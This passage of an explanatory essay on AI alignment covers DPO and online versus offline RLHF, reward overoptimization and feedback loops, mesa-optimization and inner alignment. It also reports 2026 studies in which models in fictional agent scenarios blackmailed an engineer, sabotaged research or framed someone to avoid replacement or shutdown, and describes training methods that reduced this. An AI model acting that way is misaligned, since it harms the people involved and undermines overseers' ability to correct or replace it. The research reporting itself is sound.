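The term with Z(x) is hard to compute, because it involves every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. If people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂, the probability that the policy implies for that choice is

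P(y₁ preferred) = σ(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the policy π directly to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

The carpet example shows how a policy can contain a reward. With β at 1, training made the better answer 4.45 times as likely as before and the ordinary answer 0.60 times as likely. The ratio of these two numbers is about 7.4, and its natural logarithm, about 2, is the difference between the two answers' scores. Anyone with both the original and the trained model can therefore recover the reward differences.

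DPO merges the two stages by fitting the preferences and improving the policy in one calculation, so Liu, Shi and Sun call it a "one-stage" method. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

DPO still separates collecting judgments from acting on them. In its basic form, people make all their comparisons before training starts, and nobody judges the answers that the policy learns to give. In this respect it is closer to the two-stage picture than Bai and colleagues' weekly updates, even though those updates used a separate reward model and DPO does not. The theory guarantees that DPO has the same best policy as RLHF only in ideal conditions, including a correct preference model and enough data.

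### New answers without new human judgments

A policy that keeps training on its own latest answers may improve for two reasons. People may provide new information about those answers, or training may work better on answers the policy currently gives, even if an existing reward model scores them.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the second effect. They ran offline and online training with the same human comparisons and the same training formula, one closely related to DPO. The offline version trained directly on the comparisons, while the online version used them to fit a preference model, which they then used to judge new answers from the policy.

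Both versions eventually overoptimized, but on all four datasets the online version reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the original model. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the difference. Neither the wider variety of online answers nor the quality of the offline data explained it convincingly, and larger policies didn't remove it. The offline policies were better at identifying which of two answers people preferred, but they wrote worse answers. The most useful change to the offline data was to generate it with a model close to the starting policy. The online policies' advantage shows that new answers help even when no person judges them.

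*LIONs* (2024) reports a similar saving. One round of training on 10,000 new samples, judged by an existing model, did about as well on chat benchmarks as offline DPO with 100,000.

Training on new answers can also make results worse if the reward model scoring them is unreliable. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training language models across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points, while online DPO with the same external reward model stayed within 0.2 points of it. *CroCo* attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which the online policy kept finding answers that the reward model overrated. Offline DPO used the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset, which gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

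These results are compatible. Scoring a policy's new answers with an existing reward model can improve the policy further, but only where the scores are still accurate. Where they are inaccurate, somebody has to correct the reward model.

### Offline, periodic and online RLHF compared

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct comparison of when to collect feedback. They trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 different prompts. For each prompt, a simulated rater chose between two answers. The rater was a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

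They compared four methods.

| Method | Source of the answers that raters compare | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | From scratch, after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | The current policy | A small update after every 64 choices |
| Online with uncertainty-guided queries | The current policy, with software choosing the most informative pair | A small update after every 64 choices |

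They measured success by how often the simulated rater preferred a policy's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. The last method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the signal for each of two answers is the reward model's probability that the answer would beat the other one, minus a half. If the better answer's probability is 0.7, it gets +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number to both, so a nudge of 0.01 changes the signals to +0.21 and −0.19. Saving an earlier version of the policy or slowing the training also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

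The uncertainty-guided method adds 100 small networks to the reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and every network estimates the probability that the rater would prefer one answer to another. The rater then compares the pair on which the estimates differ most. If half the estimates are 0.9 and half are 0.1, the rater's choice will show which half is wrong. If all of them are 0.5, the networks rate the answers as about equally good, so the choice is less informative.

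One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The software gave the rater a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." It could have offered "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." instead, but that comparison would have revealed almost nothing.

### What the timing and the questions each contributed

The tenfold saving comes from the whole system, and only part of it is due to interleaving. According to Asghari and colleagues, periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing informative pairs improved results much further. They plot the separate results as curves but don't say how much each change saved.

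The comparison between the two online methods is cleaner because both update after every 64 choices, and they differ mainly in whether the rater sees a random pair or the one with the most disagreement. The uncertainty-guided reward model also has a more complex final part, but a similar change didn't help the other methods. The extra improvement is therefore good evidence that choosing questions well helps.

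The difference between offline and online RLHF is harder to interpret because the methods differed in more than timing. The online method adds the nudge and trains the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline method uses random pairs. The researchers also tuned each method separately, and their best online system beat their best offline one.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, which did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method with one. Repeated versions of DPO usually add a separate preference model to judge new answers. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) similarly found in controlled experiments that this model was a key reason they beat offline DPO. A separate reward model can therefore be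 useful even when nobody intends it as a final statement of what people want.

The paper's headline figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted curves to their results and projected that the uncertainty-guided method would do as well with a million choices as offline RLHF would with a billion. This extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiment. The measured saving is large enough to matter on its own, although the raters were simulated and real people may be less consistent.

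The uncertainty-guided method selects useful questions for the rater, as an assistance robot would, but it uses uncertainty only to choose which answers the rater sees. When the policy answers a user, it doesn't take into account what it might learn later.

### When the policy shapes its own reward model

In repeated RLHF, the policy's answers become training data for the next reward model. Bai and colleagues saw this as an advantage because people can then judge answers that the previous reward model may have overrated. Gauthier and colleagues showed that the process can also fail, and they call this failure alignment collapse.

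They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing answers, and the reward model follows by fitting the judgments of those answers. A policy that took this response into account would maximize

effective reward = current reward + effect of the answer on future rewards.

Standard training leaves out the second term, because it treats the reward model as fixed. In a simplified version of the theory, the second term is proportional to

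−(r − U) × s,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, and s measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score. The term is negative for overrated answers and positive for underrated ones.

Suppose one answer has a score of 8 but a true value of 3, while another has a score and a true value of 6. Ordinary training favours the first. If the correction is half the error, the first answer's effective reward falls to 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, which is below the second answer's 6. Preferring the second answer is sensible for a policy that looks ahead, because the first will lose much of its score once the reward model learns from the judgments.

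One reason retraining may not correct the overrated answer is that the reward model may be too simple to represent what people value. Fitting the latest answers better may then make it less accurate elsewhere, and the policy can exploit the new errors. In a small simulation, Gauthier and colleagues trained a reward model on the 50 most recent samples. The standard policy at first moved towards the best possible behaviour and then drifted away. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model had too little capacity, and a larger reward model greatly improved the results.

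Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), puts an approximation of the missing term back into training. They tested two versions on a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers, the software picked the one with the highest corrected score, and the policy learned to produce answers like it. Another language model stood in for human judges during training. Afterwards, a third model compared the resulting policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

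| Version of FPO | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated judge to find the reward model's errors | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Estimates errors from changes between successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The first version needs a reliable judgment of every candidate answer, which developers wouldn't normally have. The second is more practical, but its advantage was small. It won 52.5% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

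The experiment also used a reward model with only its final layer trainable, which is close to the low-capacity condition that made collapse likely in the simulation. The win rates compare FPO with standard training, so we can't tell from them whether the standard policy ended up worse than it started.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, overoptimization shrank from round to round. Their best method, like Bai and colleagues' weekly updates, kept old comparisons and trained a new policy each round. Both practices probably weaken the feedback loop, because the reward model still has to fit the old comparisons and the new policy starts without the exploits the previous one learned.

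### The old picture or an engineering convenience

A single round of staged RLHF follows the two-stage picture. Developers fit a reward model, freeze it, and then train a policy to score highly on it.

But researchers brought back the stages to make software easier to debug and labelers easier to supervise. They didn't argue that an agent must have a complete objective before it acts, or that people couldn't correct the objective later. Ziegler and colleagues thought live feedback gave the best summaries but still recommended batches. When Asghari and colleagues found a way to keep continuous updates stable, they abandoned the stages, as one would expect if the stages were a convenience.

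The objective is also much more modest than in the two-stage picture. Ambitious value learning was supposed to find a function that a powerful optimizer could safely maximize in any situation. An RLHF reward model scores answers to prompts and is reliable mainly for answers similar to ones people have already compared. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Bai and colleagues replaced their reward models about once a week.

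Developers also stop short of fully maximizing the reward model. Most of the methods above penalize the policy for moving away from the original model. Asghari and colleagues instead penalized distance from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. For their offline version, they saved the policy at intervals and kept the one with the best ratings from the simulated rater on a set of test prompts. That choice depended on new judgments of the policy's answers after optimization had begun, which the two-stage picture does not include.

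A developer who collects one set of comparisons, trains on it once and releases the result stays closest to the two-stage order of learning and then optimizing, whether the training uses RLHF or DPO. This may work well if the optimization is light and the comparisons cover the answers the policy ends up giving. A developer who wants to optimize much harder will need new judgments, which will help only if the raters can recognize what has gone wrong.

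## Trained models that contain no separate objective

A chatbot normally runs without its reward model once training is over, while the optimizer in the two-stage picture needs its objective to make every choice. Online RLHF updates the reward model more often, but this doesn't remove the difference.

### What a reward does to a policy

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of them, training changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by the rule

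θ ← θ + α × r × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. The reward only determines how strongly training reinforces what the policy has just done.

Suppose the tidying robot has a single parameter, θ, and picks up a toy in front of it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the probability is 50%. If α is 1 and the robot earns a reward of 1 for picking up the toy, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62%. A second success raises the probability to 71%.

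Many different policies can earn the same rewards. Suppose every toy in the training rooms is red and nothing else is. The robot might learn to put toys in the toy box, or to put red things in it.

| Policy | Training room: five red toys | New room: three red toys, two blue toys, a red vase |
|---|---|---|
| Put toys in the box | Five toys in the box | Five toys in the box |
| Put red things in the box | Five toys in the box | Three toys and the vase in the box, two toys on the floor |

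Both policies collect every available reward in training, so which one the robot learns depends on something other than the reward, such as whether its network detects colour more easily than shape. A robot that looked up the family's utility function before each action would leave the vase alone in either room.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

The red objects come from *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which Turner (2022) argues against the common assumption that a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as possible. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. A tidying robot of this kind would ignore the toys if it could reach the button its trainer presses to reward it.

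Turner argues that training strengthened the computations the robot was using when the rewards arrived, which were those for recognizing toys, reaching for them and carrying them to the box. Training did not strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot was not having any. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave more toys on the floor. A robot that cares about tidying would therefore leave the button alone, like the "realistic" chess player of Everitt and colleagues.

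The usual objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward in training, which in this case includes tidy toys and red things in boxes.

This defeats the claim that reward-seeking follows automatically from the definition of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, because seeking reward is one of the motives that fit the training record. Turner acknowledges that reward-seeking has an advantage when an agent trains on many tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets. Each task reinforces its own narrow skills, but all of them could reinforce a motive to get reward.

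Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so, unlike the robot, they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner did not analyse pretrained models in 2022. He later accepted this point but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not turn a model into a reward optimizer.

The essay also covers only policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Much of the two-stage optimizer is still present in AlphaZero, which searches for winning moves, and in a chatbot that writes several answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest.

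### Objectives that arise during training

A trained model might not pursue its reward and still pursue something. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered the case in which training produces a model that itself searches for good plans. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer and the standard by which it ranks plans its mesa-objective. The training process is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it uses is the base objective. In symbols, training looks for

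θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The first expression scores only the policy π_θ, which is what the model does. O_mesa appears only in the second expression, inside the model's own search. Designers choose O_base, either by writing it or by training a model of it, but they cannot directly choose O_mesa.

A search for good plans is a compact way to cope with many different rooms, so training may produce a model that contains one. The search needs an objective, a standard for ranking plans. Several objectives would lead to the same behaviour on the training data, so the model may end up with the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the model's objective match the training objective the inner alignment problem.

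A misguided policy can behave differently if it searches over plans. Suppose the family move the red vase to a high shelf. A robot that has only learned to grab red things in front of it will leave the vase there. A robot that ranks plans by how many red things end up in the box may push a chair to the shelf and climb up to get it. The second robot has an explicit objective, although nobody wrote it or inferred it from the family's behaviour.

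One reply is that trained networks may not contain a separate objective. Researchers trained a network to steer a mouse through computer mazes in which the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on distances within the maze. Turner and others examined the network and suspected that it had several competing habits whose influence varied with the situation. They acknowledged that some simple utility function might still predict its behaviour.

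The maze network is small, so it doesn't settle what larger models contain. But the warning about identical training behaviour applies even to models without an internal search, since the grabbing robot also puts a low-lying vase in the box. An internal search makes a robot more skilful and persistent in carrying out the same mistake.

### The pull towards maximizers

Some researchers expect capable systems to act like maximizers, however today's networks work internally. A company that wants results will prefer a system that finds its own way to a goal, because it can use methods its designers never thought of. Competitors will then have to match it. Shah accepted in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that this economic argument made goal-directed AI quite likely by default.

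In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, argued that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free". Dai added that other designs have to achieve efficiency and safety separately, and that competition may push developers back towards goal-directed agents. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped that developers could be persuaded of the danger. Shah recognized that this reply depends on developers judging the risk correctly and not racing one another.

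Dai also pointed out that goal-directed agents have a body of theory behind them, but it wasn't clear that the alternatives could have one. Shah agreed that this was the alternatives' biggest drawback. Dai considered the two approaches about equally unpromising. Shah was more optimistic about the alternatives, mainly because a solution without a formal theory seemed likely to be good enough.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

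Christiano's alternative was an "act-based" agent, which takes the action its user would most approve of. The tidying robot's original rule predicted the outcomes of each action and added up their utilities. An act-based robot uses

a* = argmaxₐ V(a),

where V(a) is a number from 0 to 1 for how highly the user would rate action a after thinking it over. The user's judgment of the consequences is already part of V, so nobody has to write down or infer a utility function for states of the world.

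This helps with Soares's problem of a robot that deletes the software that processes new labels. An act-based robot would estimate how the parents would rate the deletion itself, and they would presumably rate it near zero. The parents also don't have to decide what they want for all time, because they judge one action at a time.

The rule still contains an argmax, and a learned V will contain errors. If the robot searches through enough actions, it may find one that V greatly overrates, just as it found the plan to hide the mess behind the sofa. V is also limited by what the parents can foresee. If they would approve of a cleaning product that slowly ruins the floor, V will rate it highly too. Developers can avoid the explicit search by training a policy to produce approved actions directly. RLHF on chatbots comes close to this, because people rate an answer rather than the state of the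 world it leads to.

Shah drew a more general contrast between building a system that could maximize any function, then trying to supply the right one, and building a system whose way of reasoning already has the properties its designers want. One example of the second approach is an AI that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It would not stop people from giving it a new instruction, because it understands that they wouldn't want to be stopped. Another example is a collection of AI services, each with a short, limited task, such as an hour's planning.

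One could redescribe the first system as a maximizer of "following orders without doing anything people would reliably judge crazy". Shah resisted this description because it brings back the worry about getting the function slightly wrong. That worry may not make sense for a system that isn't built around such a function. Assistance games fall in between, since the machine has a goal but the content of that goal comes from a person.

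Shah claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule out such systems, and didn't claim to know how to build them. For these systems, the difficulty moves to training, where developers have to make common sense part of how the model reasons. A model can display common sense throughout training without having learned it in a form that applies outside training.

### How far trained values carry over

By 2026, researchers could test this on language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure seen in Claude 4 and in other companies' models. In fictional scenarios, an AI working as an agent sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer, to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage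 and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI declines them and explains its ethical reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

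The second row is surprising because every conversation in that set showed the right action in a situation much like the test, yet the model still misbehaved about two-thirds as often as before. The last set resembled the test far less, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, but it worked as well as 28 times as much of the other material. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%.

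Low scores on the test could also be misleading. Training directly on similar temptations did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one sabotage test, the model behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is hard to reconcile with a single stored objective that guides everything the model does, because changing the AI's name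 should not change which actions serve that objective.

They therefore tried changing the background knowledge by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Few of these texts were about anything like blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

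Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, produced a real version of the two policies in the table of red toys. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were consistent with either value, so the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned.

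Li and colleagues used the same method on two larger Qwen models in scenarios where an AI learns that its company may replace it. Training the models on documents about the intended principles, then on examples, cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With much more training data, the examples with reasoning worked as well in one of the models, so the documents may matter less in very large training runs.

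Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour well beyond the training scenarios. They got the same result with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but much weaker results with others, perhaps because their data were not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

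In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, had found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which included both a narrow failure and a broad success, but it is a reason not to assume that the successful methods have solved the problem in general. Kutasov and colleagues also cautioned against assuming this. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, likewise judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

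Without a separate objective to read, investigators have to work out a model's aims from its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal activity. Lindsey reports that written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their steps. The two-stage picture had the advantage that people would know where to find the learned utility function, even if it was wrong.

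### What remains of the utility function

The deployed model no longer contains a separate utility function, but the theory of how to train it still uses one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out that RLHF, and even DPO, still represent human preferences as a reward or utility function. Both methods therefore still assume that people's values can be expressed as a single number.

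Researchers also tend to describe failures as a mismatch between the utility function a model has learned and the one people intended. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align a system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. Training on a constitution is a partial step in this direction, because it gives the model reasons and a description of a character as well as scores. Anthropic still uses a preference model and reinforcement learning alongside this training.

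### Whether to divide alignment in two

Describing the problem in terms of mismatched functions suggests two tasks, specifying the right objective (outer alignment) and making the model pursue it (inner alignment). This resembles the two-stage picture, except that training replaces the handover.

The best argument for the division is that the two kinds of error need different remedies. Suppose the tidying robot puts the red vase in the toy box. If its reward function gives a point for any object in the box, the function is wrong, and training in more rooms would only reinforce the mistake. If the function penalizes putting the vase there but no training room contained a vase, the function is fine and the robot needs training in more varied rooms. Developers can ask which error occurred without assuming that the robot has an objective inside it.

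Turner rejects the division and recognizes "only one question", which is how to grow good cognition inside the trained agent. On this view, a reward function doesn't have to be safe to maximize. Suppose the robot gets a point each time a toy enters the box. A perfect maximizer would repeatedly tip the toys out and put them back, but a robot that never tries this in training may learn to tidy up. Conversely, the red-object policy shows that a faultless reward function can still train the wrong behaviour. A correct objective is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good policy, although it becomes more important as training gets longer and the policy has more chances to discover that tipping the toys out lets it earn more points.

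The blackmail experiments don't divide neatly into the two jobs either. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to choose which refusals to train on, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They suspect that the preference model, which served as the objective, had a poor grasp of how an AI should behave in such situations, as did Claude itself. Part of the remedy was to change what Claude had learned about AIs before it received any reward, which belongs to neither job.

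The division helps to work out what went wrong in a particular case. It revives the two-stage picture only if developers perfect the objective first and look for a way to install it afterwards. Developers still need to get the objective right. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating, and they list making rewards consistent with the constitution among the remaining tasks.
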